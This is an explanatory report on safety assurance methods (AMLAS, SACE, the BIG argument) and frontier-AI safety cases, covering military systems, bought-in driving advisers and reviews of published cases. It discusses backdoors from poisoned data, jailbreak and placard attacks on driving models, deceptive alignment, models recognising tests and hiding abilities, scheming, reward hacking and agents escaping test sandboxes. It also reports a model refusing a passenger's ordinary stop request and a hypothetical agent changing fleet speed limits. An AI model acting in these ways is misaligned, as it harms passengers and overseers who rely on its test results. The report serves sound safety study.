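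Barker and colleagues propose using a newer technical report on AI alongside IEC 61508. The report sorts AI into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class 1, and Class 2 needs extra measures such as backups and limits on use. No known measures are enough for Class 3, which includes a controller that keeps learning at sea. Their hypothetical collision-avoidance system falls into Class 2 because its model stays fixed and radar backs up the cameras.

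This is a useful way to decide what not to build, but their worked example does not solve the numerical problem. For example, the team must specify the amount of data and the number of people labelling it, with no guidance on how much data or how many people would be enough.

### An enemy who chooses the inputs

The random tests in stage 5 of AMLAS can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary conditions. An enemy will look for the conditions in which it fails. Suppose a "red team", whose job is to attack the system, tries 50 disguises on a small boat and the ship's detector misses one. The miss rate in the test is 2%. But an enemy who finds the same disguise can use it on every boat, and the miss rate in battle could then approach 100%. (The numerical examples in the rest of this section are also illustrations.)

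The same problem affects stage 2, where a robustness requirement might cover fog and glare but not deliberate deception. It also weakens the voting designs in SACE, because one disguise may fool every detector.

Stage 3 is also open to attack. Dstl warns that changing a small amount of training data can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only in specific circumstances. Ordinary testing could easily miss the backdoor. Dstl recommends using trustworthy data sources, searching trained models for backdoors, checking whether backup systems share training data, and using red teams.

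The ministry requires a security analysis that covers the intended operating context, and says it should include the supply chain and data sources. The team must also tell the risk owner about any known weakness that remains. These requirements do not produce a reliable failure rate for an attack nobody has thought of. A reviewer would learn more from a list of the attacks the red team tried, and how long it spent on them, than from the percentage that failed.

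### Scarce and secret data

Stages 3 and 5 of AMLAS both need data, and the military may have very little about the things it most needs to recognise. Suppose a navy has 40 independent recordings of a rare missile. If it uses all 40 for verification and the detector finds the missile every time, the highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

The detector could therefore miss one missile in fourteen even with a perfect score. The navy would also have no real recordings left for training.

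Simulated recordings can help, but the Ministry of Defence advises teams to check them for features that a model may rely on but people do not notice. For example, an expert might find simulated missiles convincing while the detector learns to identify them by their unusually sharp edges.

Secrecy limits who can check the work. A model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and combining several sources may raise its classification. If full access is impossible, the ministry wants another way to give people enough understanding, but does not specify one. A cleared assessor could examine everything and then give operators a list of the model's limits without revealing the data. That would help operators, but outside researchers could not find mistakes as they can with the public SMIRK case.

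### Operating somewhere new

A military force may have to use a system outside the operating context that the team defined in SACE stage 1. For example, a collision-avoidance system developed for ferries might rely on other ships broadcasting their positions, but many ships may turn off their transmitters in a war zone.

The Ministry of Defence calls the difference between civil and military conditions the "military delta". A project that buys a civil robotic or autonomous system must identify this difference and test how much it reduces performance. The project can also limit where and when the system operates, or which functions it uses.

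Barker and colleagues suggest a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which a vessel starts with close human control in familiar waters and gains independence as evidence accumulates. This suits a long peacetime programme but is much less useful to a commander who needs the vessel in an unfamiliar port at short notice.

SACE stage 7 also becomes harder. Many civil robots can respond to an unfamiliar situation by stopping, but a boat that stops under fire may be in greater danger than one that keeps moving. The ministry therefore wants designers to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (keep working after a failure). A boat might need both options and a rule for choosing between them that still works if the boat loses contact with its operator.

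### Accepting more risk to complete a mission

In SACE stage 3, the team defines "sufficiently safe" before the system enters service. In military operations, the acceptable risk can change with the mission. Consider a minehunting boat that has two settings for a channel with 25 mines:

| Setting | Share of mines missed | Expected number missed | False alarms | Time spent checking false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
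| Careful | 1% | 0.25 | 40 | 20 hours |
| Fast | 4% | 1 | 8 | 4 hours |

The careful setting is clearly better before a routine voyage, but the fast setting might save more lives if a ship must bring wounded people through the channel within six hours. A safety case with a single fixed limit on missed mines would cover only one of these situations.

The ministry accepts that projects may have to trade ethical risk against military effectiveness. It requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that the organisation identifies and manages the resulting risks, but it gives no formula for the trade-off. The developers could provide evidence for both settings and state who may switch between them. Commanders would then know what they would give up by searching faster, although the accuracy of the figures would depend on how closely the real mines resembled those in the tests.

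### When the system is meant to cause harm

A weapon that works as intended may kill someone, so in SACE stage 2 the team has to separate intended harm from other harm instead of treating every injury as a hazard. For an armed drone, the hazards would include attacking civilians, attacking its own side, and firing without authority. Engineers could analyse these with the existing method. But whether a person is a lawful target may depend on facts that cameras cannot detect, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

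PRAISE is harder to adapt because it requires that any group bearing a risk also receive some benefit. The target of a weapon bears the greatest risk and receives no benefit. A team could exclude targets from the argument, but the ministry includes them among the people whose interests a project must assess.

The ministry distinguishes intended military effects from wider harm, and expects projects to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs that harm. It pays special attention to AI that contributes to the use of physical force. All military AI must comply with the law of armed conflict, and the ministry also requires meaningful human control.

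That last requirement needs its own evidence. An operator who has ten seconds to approve each target and has agreed with the system 200 times in a row can still refuse, but may no longer be checking. A safety team could test this by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the operator rejects.

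## Applying the method to systems built on general-purpose models

York did not design AMLAS for general-purpose models, which suppliers build without one final system in mind. Paterson and colleagues write in a footnote that they are mainly concerned with conventional components such as image classifiers, not generative AI such as large language models. But car makers and hospitals can now buy general-purpose models and put them into safety-critical systems, so it matters how much of the method still works.

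Suppose a self-driving car meets a police officer who is waving traffic through a red light. The car's own software recognises a person and a red light but not the gesture. The car therefore sends the camera image to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text and replies in text, and the car's planning software decides whether to act on the advice. An outside supplier trained the model on material from the web, does not disclose that material, and can update the model at any time. (The figures for this adviser are illustrations, not York's.)

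### Stages 1 and 2: giving the model a narrow job

Stage 1 applies almost unchanged. The team can still describe the road, the car and the model's role as adviser, and set a requirement such as "when an officer signals the car to stop, the model advises stopping". Analysing how the outputs could fail is harder, because free text can be wrong in so many ways. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that driving models of this kind may report objects that do not exist or misread traffic, causing phantom braking or missed pedestrians.

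The team can make the analysis manageable by programming the planner to accept only five answers from the model: stop, wait, proceed slowly, pull over, and no advice. The model could still give the wrong answer, but engineers can work out what would happen if it did.

A short list of answers also keeps much of stage 2 usable, because testers can count how often the model gives the right one. Robustness is harder to specify. The stop-sign detector had to cope with fog, glare and damage, but the adviser must also cope with differences in how the question is worded and with any words in the picture, such as a protester's placard telling cars to go. The survey cites RoboPAIR, an attack on a driving model called Dolphins, as a sign that driving models inherit general-purpose models' vulnerability to manipulation.

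Passengers may also give instructions. Yu and colleagues extended the usual hazard analysis for SimLingo to record safe instructions as well as dangerous ones, across nine driving situations. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so a requirement has to specify both the instruction and the situation. This greatly increases the number of cases to test.

### Stage 3: data that nobody on the team chose

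Stage 3 is affected most, because the car maker cannot check the relevance, completeness, accuracy or balance of pictures it has never seen. If most of the police officers in those pictures were American, the model might misread British hand signals, and the team would have no data set to check for the imbalance.

The team can still apply the four properties to the data it controls: its test scenes, any documents the model looks up before answering, and any examples used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

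Extra testing only partly makes up for the loss of traceability from data to model. Testers can sample only a few of the situations on an open road, and good training data give a reviewer some reason to expect sensible behaviour in the others. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers from York and Jaguar Land Rover, describes this loss as a fundamental change for safety-critical industries.

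### Stages 4 and 5: choosing and testing a model that others trained

The car maker can use the stage 4 development log to record how it compared suppliers and wrote its prompts. It can record how the supplier trained the model only if the supplier shares its records.

Fine-tuning gives the team more control, but it can have unintended effects even when the data appears harmless, a finding by Qi and colleagues that the York and Jaguar Land Rover researchers cite. After fine-tuning the adviser on road scenes, the team should therefore also repeat tests that have little to do with roads, such as those for resistance to manipulation.

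Independent testers can still try to make the model fail in stage 5, but they cannot keep public images out of the training data of a supplier that has already copied much of the web. Suppose 40% of the test scenes were in the training data, and the model is right on 99% of those and 90% of the others. Its error rate on the test would be 6.4%, although its error rate on new scenes is 10%. The testers should record new scenes and get the supplier to agree not to train on them, because running the test on the supplier's computers gives the supplier the images.

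The model's answer to the same question may also vary from one trial to the next. If its advice about a particular scene is dangerous once in 20 attempts, a single trial will miss the problem 95% of the time. Testers would need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. Formal proof is not a realistic alternative. It requires the model's weights, which many suppliers keep secret, and in York's haze experiments it was feasible only for very small networks.

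### Stage 6: when the supplier changes the model

Integration tests and shadow deployments work much as before, but their results apply only to the model version tested. If the team needs eight weeks to verify a version and the supplier replaces it every six, the safety case will never describe the model in the car. The car maker can pay the supplier to keep the tested version available, but probably not for the fifteen years a car may stay on the road.

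York's transfer assurance method, which reuses evidence after a change, is not much help here. It depends on knowing which parts of the model changed, and the supplier may not disclose this.

### Four models and thirty spoken commands

The York and Jaguar Land Rover researchers tested language models in Talk2Drive, an existing open-source program that transcribes a driver's speech and then uses a language model to choose a command for the car. They gave each of four models 30 spoken instructions, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. They ran the test on a laptop and did not drive a car.

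| Model | Average response time | Longest response time | Distance travelled in the longest time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 64 metres |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 63 metres |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 73 metres |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17 seconds | 105 seconds | 1.5 kilometres |

The distances are calculated from the published times. Even the fastest model was too slow for emergency steering. The researchers conclude that models that reason at length before answering are "entirely unsuitable" for cars, but they measured only one such model and abandoned a test of another because it was so slow. The acceptable delay depends on the task, since a stationary car could wait several seconds for advice about a police officer's gesture.

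Some of the answers were more worrying than the delays. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help. Refusing an unclear request may be sensible for a chatbot, but it is dangerous in a car. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right-hand lane. The transcription came out blank, but Claude Opus 4.5 still chose the command to change lanes to the left.

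That error began in the speech recogniser. The researchers spoke each instruction again for every model, so the models sometimes received different words. Replaying one set of recordings would have given a fairer comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment shows such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen on the road.

They also drew a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, but left it incomplete. One gap is that nobody has worked out how a safety monitor for the language model would work. Another is that a common safeguard is to give the model written instructions on how to behave, which some critics liken to "a fox guarding the henhouse".

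### What York has adapted so far

York has developed the method further for reinforcement learning. In the version of AMLAS by Imrie and colleagues, stage 3 produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of three data sets, because the model learns from its own actions. The four data properties apply to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the vehicle's movements accurately and cover the whole operating environment. In stage 4, the developers record the reward function and look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by behaving in a way nobody wanted.

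The simulated delivery vehicle failed two requirements when it started near an obstacle, and its passes were also weak evidence. It reached its goal in 60.2% of 1,000 internal tests, where the requirement was 60%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% could quite easily score that by luck.

The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and checked it with formal methods. The published formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results are sensible, so the error is probably only in the paper, but it shows why stage 5 includes justifying how a requirement was translated into mathematics.

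Habli and colleagues describe an earlier medical use of AMLAS, on a model that recommended vasopressor doses for sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can harm patients. Doctors made them in 3% of cases, while the model recommended them in 35%. Adding a penalty for such changes, and giving the model information about the relative change in dose, cut the model's rate to 8%, which was still nearly three times the doctors' rate.

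In both examples, the developers controlled the training. A car maker that buys its adviser could borrow the idea of a verification plan but could not change the reward function.

The York project closest to the car example is SAFER-ADS, which studies frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) in automated driving. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), it received £460,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Simon Burton's team planned to simulate realistic driving scenarios and examine what happens when assurance moves from narrow components, such as object classifiers, to AI with a broader role. It also planned to write a safety case compatible with the car industry's standards.

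The project does not appear to have published any results by late 2026. In the paper by Burton and colleagues, three of its members examine why safety arguments for AI-based systems are uncertain and propose ways to bring the assurance of these systems closer to that of conventional ones. This is useful groundwork, but it does not show whether a frontier model can drive safely. ARIA funded the project through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

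### The four parts of the BIG argument

York's broader answer is the BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as privacy. "Integrated" means connecting the ethical, social and technical arguments, and "grounded" means keeping to established safety practice. The argument has four modules:

| Module | What the car maker would argue | Basis | State of development |
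|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Using the cars is ethically acceptable | PRAISE | Full set of patterns |
| System safety | The car is safe inside and outside its operating context | SACE | Eight stages with patterns |
| Purpose-specific model | The stop-sign detector meets its safety requirements | AMLAS | Six stages with patterns and published cases |
| General-purpose model | The bought-in model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | A 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues | One pattern |

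The lower modules support the higher ones. One ethics argument may rest on several system arguments. For example, an aviation service may need one for equipment in the aircraft and another for equipment on the ground. Each system argument rests on arguments about the models inside the system. An optional link lets the argument for a purpose-specific model draw on the argument for the general-purpose model it was developed from.

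A discovery in one module can therefore change the others. If tests of the bought-in model show that a placard can fool it, the car's engineers might require a person in a control room to approve any advice to pass a red light. The ethics argument would then have to cover the longer wait for passengers.

For a car with a bought-in adviser, the link between the two model arguments should not be optional, because the adviser inherits the general-purpose model's weaknesses. The general-purpose module also leaves the car maker's main question largely unanswered. A team using its pattern argues, for each capability, either that the capability cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The work behind the module mostly concerns dangers such as a model helping someone build weapons. A team could add "misreads a police officer's signal" to the unacceptable outcomes, but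 the module does not explain how to produce the missing evidence about training data.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on such arguments is at an early stage and lacks independent scrutiny. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is more confident, and presents the BIG argument as supporting the safe deployment of frontier models. The BIG argument is better described as a plan for connecting four arguments, one of which is still mostly unwritten. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) develops it for engineers who integrate models whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

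### Upstream and downstream safety

The BIG argument depends on the distinction between upstream and downstream safety, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) sets out in detail. Upstream safety concerns the model itself, such as whether it can evade human control or help someone make a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a system in the setting where it is used, such as whether an autonomous car hits a pedestrian. Upstream work mostly tests what a model can do, while downstream work traces how faults and decisions lead to harm.

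Upstream test results for a general-purpose model are hard to interpret without a use in mind. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get past a model's safeguards can have success rates in the tens of percent, while a safety-critical system may have to fail less than once in a million operations. Whether the model's rate is acceptable depends on what a successful attacker could do in a particular system.

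McDermid and colleagues suggest turning upstream findings into "deviation classes", which are general ways a model can go wrong, and using these in each system's hazard analysis. For the adviser, a tendency to invent objects could become two specific hazards: reporting a police officer who isn't there, and reporting a "go" signal that nobody gave. The researchers call the idea speculative and expect it to need software tools, because general-purpose models change too quickly to analyse by hand.

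Experience from downstream safety also shows a weakness in using AI to check AI. Suppose the adviser is wrong 2% of the time and a second model misses 5% of the adviser's mistakes. Bad advice gets through once in 1,000 cases if the failures are independent, but it could get through as often as once in 50 if both are versions of the same underlying model and have the same blind spots.

### Can a model cause harm on its own?

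In a footnote to the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues write that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm "on its own". Their example is a model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, where harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources. The same reasoning applies to the adviser, whose text cannot hurt anyone until the planner acts on it.

The claim is less helpful when software lets the model act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands. For example, a taxi company might give a model access to its fleet's settings and ask it to reduce delays, and the model might raise the speed limit in 500 cars. No person would have intended harm or approved the change.

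York could reply that the fleet software and the permission to change settings are part of the system, so the model still did not act alone. That is correct, and it points engineers to an effective remedy, removing the permission. But if everything that lets a model act counts as part of the system, then by definition no model ever acts alone, and saying so cannot show that any model is safe.

An agent's system is also harder to analyse than a car's. An agent with a web browser and a bank account could do so many things that a team would struggle to define its operating context for SACE, unless the agent was as tightly restricted as the adviser with five answers.

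Some dangers also carry over with the model from one system to the next. McDermid and colleagues compare them to an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results are unreliable for every car, hospital and office that uses it. Habli and colleagues accept this in their conclusion, describing hiding behaviour during testing and undermining oversight as concerning in any context. They want developers to show "with high confidence" that models do not behave in these ways, and to assess the safety risk once they know how the model will be used.

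## Safety cases for frontier models themselves

Developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a frontier model once it is released. One customer may build it into a car, and another may ask it for help attacking a power station. Some AI safety researchers therefore want developers to argue that the model itself will not cause a catastrophe, however it is used.

### How AI safety researchers took up safety cases

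In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed such arguments in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below a limit, such as 0.1%. They described four kinds of argument:

| Kind of argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
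| Control | The model could not cause one under the restrictions in place |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the model safe |

They expected developers to start with inability and move down the list as models became more powerful. They also rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful models, and gave none the highest rating on all three.

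The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. Its researchers wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. They planned to write "sketches" instead, guessing at the missing evidence so that others could look for flaws. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) then explained how companies and regulators could use safety cases. In its example, the safety case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new one.

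### Arguing that a model cannot help a hacker

The institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out one inability argument in detail. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start from the threat that a model could help a "technical non-expert", someone with technical skills who is not a cybersecurity specialist, find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They choose one of the easiest dangerous attacks because a model that cannot help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with harder ones.

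Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The developer measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, and then tests the model. Each step needs its own support:

| Step | What the developer must show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
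| Choose the threats | The list includes the easiest dangerous attacks | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| Choose the exercises | A model that fails them would also fail to help with a real attack | The developer may pick exercises that its model does badly |
| Set the threshold | The scores distinguish non-experts from apprentices | Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers |
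| Test the model | It scores below the threshold despite the testers' best efforts | An attacker may have better training data, or the model may underperform on purpose |

Suppose, for illustration, that apprentices solve 12 of 40 exercises on average and the model solves 9. This suggests that the model is below the threshold, but only weakly, because if the exercises are equally hard and independent, a model exactly as good as an apprentice would solve 9 or fewer about one time in five. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* accepts that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold.

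Leading models have since become much better at such tasks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began completing expert-level ones, which typically require over ten years of experience. A developer of a leading model would now struggle to make this argument and would need to rely on safeguards or the model's good behaviour instead.

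### York's objections

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) list 13 of these papers and company policies and argue that the documents use the term "safety case" without applying enough of the method. None of the research they list had gone through formal peer review.

Their main objection is to starting the safety argument only when the model is ready for release. Engineers make an aircraft safe through careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the reason to trust it. The equivalent decisions for a model include removing information about weapons from the training data and avoiding designs that hide the model's reasoning. An argument started at release may omit these decisions and rest mostly on the developer's failure to find a problem.

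This is a fair criticism of the cyber template, although Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that decisions before release matter too. A model that truly cannot find software weaknesses is harmless in that respect, however carelessly its developer trained it. But, as with the car's bought-in adviser, a reviewer who knows how the developer trained the model has more reason to believe the test results.

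Feakins and colleagues also object that researchers define hazards inconsistently. The definitions of serious harm certainly vary:

| Where the definition appears | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | For example, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths |
| Buhl and colleagues, general definition | For example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
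| Buhl and colleagues, example safety case | An event that kills at least 1,000 people |

Safety engineers normally identify hazards first, then consider how severe the harm could be. For instance, a model pursuing the wrong goal is a hazard even if the first result is trivial. A developer can reasonably give priority to catastrophes, but should still record minor incidents, because the same fault might later cause a major one.

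The third objection is that some of these cases use evidence where they need an argument. In the cyber template, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel kinds of attack rests directly on evidence of monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline. GSN allows evidence to support a claim directly, so the objection is weak as a point about notation. The logic is a much more serious problem, because monitoring might limit the damage from a novel attack but cannot show that there is no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that harm could happen too fast for anyone to respond and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

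The York researchers are less convincing about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues suggested that an independent team should write the case against a model while the developer writes the case for it. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Haddon-Cave did want to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" after the Nimrod accident, but this history is not a reason to reject a second team, which could find problems the developer has overlooked.

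### York's own example

Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN argument, whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. They divide this claim between two hazardous events. The first is the model giving out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has different goals that it may pursue later.

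For each event, the developer argues that it has put enough controls in place during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence includes:

| Event | Control | Evidence the developer would supply |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information | Filter the training data | An X% fall in harmful outputs compared with earlier models |
| CBRN information | Give the model written rules | More than X hours of attempts before anyone gets past them |
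| Deceptive alignment | Supervise the model's reasoning during training | An X% rise in how faithfully its stated reasoning reflects its actual reasoning |
| Deceptive alignment | Examine the model's internal workings | Signs that it recognised a test in fewer than X% of examples |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitor the model after release | X% accuracy in detecting unfaithful reasoning |

The Xs are in the original. Argument patterns normally contain blanks, but here they include the hardest decisions, such as how often a model may recognise a test before the test's results become unreliable.

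The example answers York's objection about timing and works fairly well for CBRN information. A model that was never trained on the details of a weapon is less likely to reveal them, and the developer can check the filter separately from the model. The example helps less with the other two problems. The developer must still decide what counts as catastrophic and choose between two published definitions of deceptive alignment. Many of the claims also rest directly on a test result, without an argument that the result means what it appears to mean, even though that argument is the most important part for deceptive alignment.

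### When a model recognises the test

Most of York's methods assume that a learned component, like a brake, works the same way whether or not it is being tested, so its behaviour on a good sample of inputs indicates how it will behave in service. Frontier AI researchers could object that this assumption may fail for their models.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations in which it believes nobody is testing it. It recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in them. The testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their tests, and running thousands more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

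Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the developer would first have to rule out the possibility that the model had only become better at recognising tests, which could produce the same reduction.

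*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises a report, backed by more than 30 countries, which warns that models are learning to tell safety evaluations from real use.

Frontier researchers have a partial remedy that York's example lacks. Goemans and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the dangerous tasks before concluding that it cannot do them. This training would make it hard for a model to keep hiding its ability. They accept that fine-tuning can miss an ability if the solutions are poor or the model does not generalise from them. It also addresses hidden abilities rather than hidden goals, so it would help with the cyber argument much more than with deceptive alignment.

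York's suggestion of examining the model's internal workings is promising because, like fine-tuning, it does not depend entirely on how the model chooses to behave. A developer could use both methods and investigate any disagreement between the results.

### Danger before release

A model can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it. For example, a developer could give a hacking exercise to several agents that all run the same unreleased model in an isolated test environment. The agents could escape the environment and attack another company's computers.

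A safety case that covered only the public release would come too late to prevent this, which supports York's objection about timing. The developer would need to treat the exercise as a hazardous use of the model and analyse it separately. Clymer and colleagues' framework covers internal use, including tests of a model in a less secure environment than before, but a developer would have to make the safety argument before starting the test.

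A team could apply conventional engineering to the test environment by treating it as a system that must prevent agents from reaching an outside network or exchanging messages with each other. Engineers can check both requirements without knowing the agents' goals. But they should assume that the agents will try to break the isolation, and so have people try to break it as well as running random tests.

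### Do safety cases help a company reason well?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) argues that writing a safety case could harm researchers' judgement because their task is to explain why a model is safe. Leveson made a similar criticism of safety cases in other industries. Greenblatt adds that an AI company would probably not stop if it couldn't make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a bad one.

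Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including security incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Outside experts without a financial interest would review each report, check what the company had removed from the public version, and comment on the level of risk.

The main counterargument is that safety cases put the burden of proof on developers. When evidence is scarce, a risk report may conclude that nobody has found compelling signs of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. Under a safety case regime, the same lack of evidence means the company has failed to show that its model is safe. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear this burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead to strong action.

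Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Doing so would make it more like a risk report, but the company would still have an incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. A regulator with the power to refuse a release could change that incentive, but without one, Greenblatt's proposal seems more realistic.

Clymer, whose paper helped to start this work, now takes a similar view of the near term. In replies published in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Clymer favours risk reports because they take less work and are politically easier to adopt. But Clymer disagrees with Greenblatt about the effect on researchers. Thinking about safety cases drew Clymer's attention to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Both effects are plausible, and they may depend on whether the researcher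 is free to conclude that the model is unsafe.

### Who still promises safety cases?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "supplemental safety case" to inform the assessment of any model that reaches a critical capability level, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. This is version 3.1, from April 2026, the latest the company listed in July. When Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier version, it also said that general release would go ahead only if a corporate governance body approved the safety case.

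A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels needs no safety case, because the company treats its risk as acceptable. That decision is itself an inability argument, and it depends on the same assumptions about tests as the cyber template. The framework therefore requires a written case only after the inability argument, which is the simplest kind, has failed.

Anthropic's approach has moved closer to Greenblatt's. In 2024 its plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases", according to the AI Security Institute. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy came with risk reports, the first of which is 104 pages long. A commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the report informs release decisions but does not automatically determine them. It also complains that the report omits some risks and suggests adding a section to explain why. A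 risk report can contain a safety case, so the new format alone does not mean that Anthropic has abandoned safety cases.

In 2024, the institute said the British government had committed to doing research and advising companies. This commitment is much weaker than the legal duty on an offshore oil operator. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues wrote that frontier AI still lacked the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

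### One published case and its outside review

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covers only the risk of severe harm from misalignment. The company argues that to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances. It cites test results as evidence that Gemini lacks both.

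*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They could not tell whether it had informed the decision to release the model or was only a research exercise. The case did not define "severe harm". It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

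The reviewers' strongest challenge was to the claim about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. One bad change got past ordinary checks, with no need for prolonged concealment. A misaligned model with permission to issue updates might do the same. It would have to make the change look innocent, but that may take much less skill than the best human deceivers have.

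Their other main example is weaker. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

The reviewers also noticed that the case could soon become invalid. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state which observations would invalidate it.

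This independent review covers a published but partial safety case, which leaves out misuse and ordinary mistakes. The reviewers did not have the hazard analysis or other engineering documents that should support the case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond an initial clarification and giving it a chance to comment on a draft. They identify the closest comparable work as the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Their own review appeared in April 2026, about a year after people began using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they had no power to stop the model's release.
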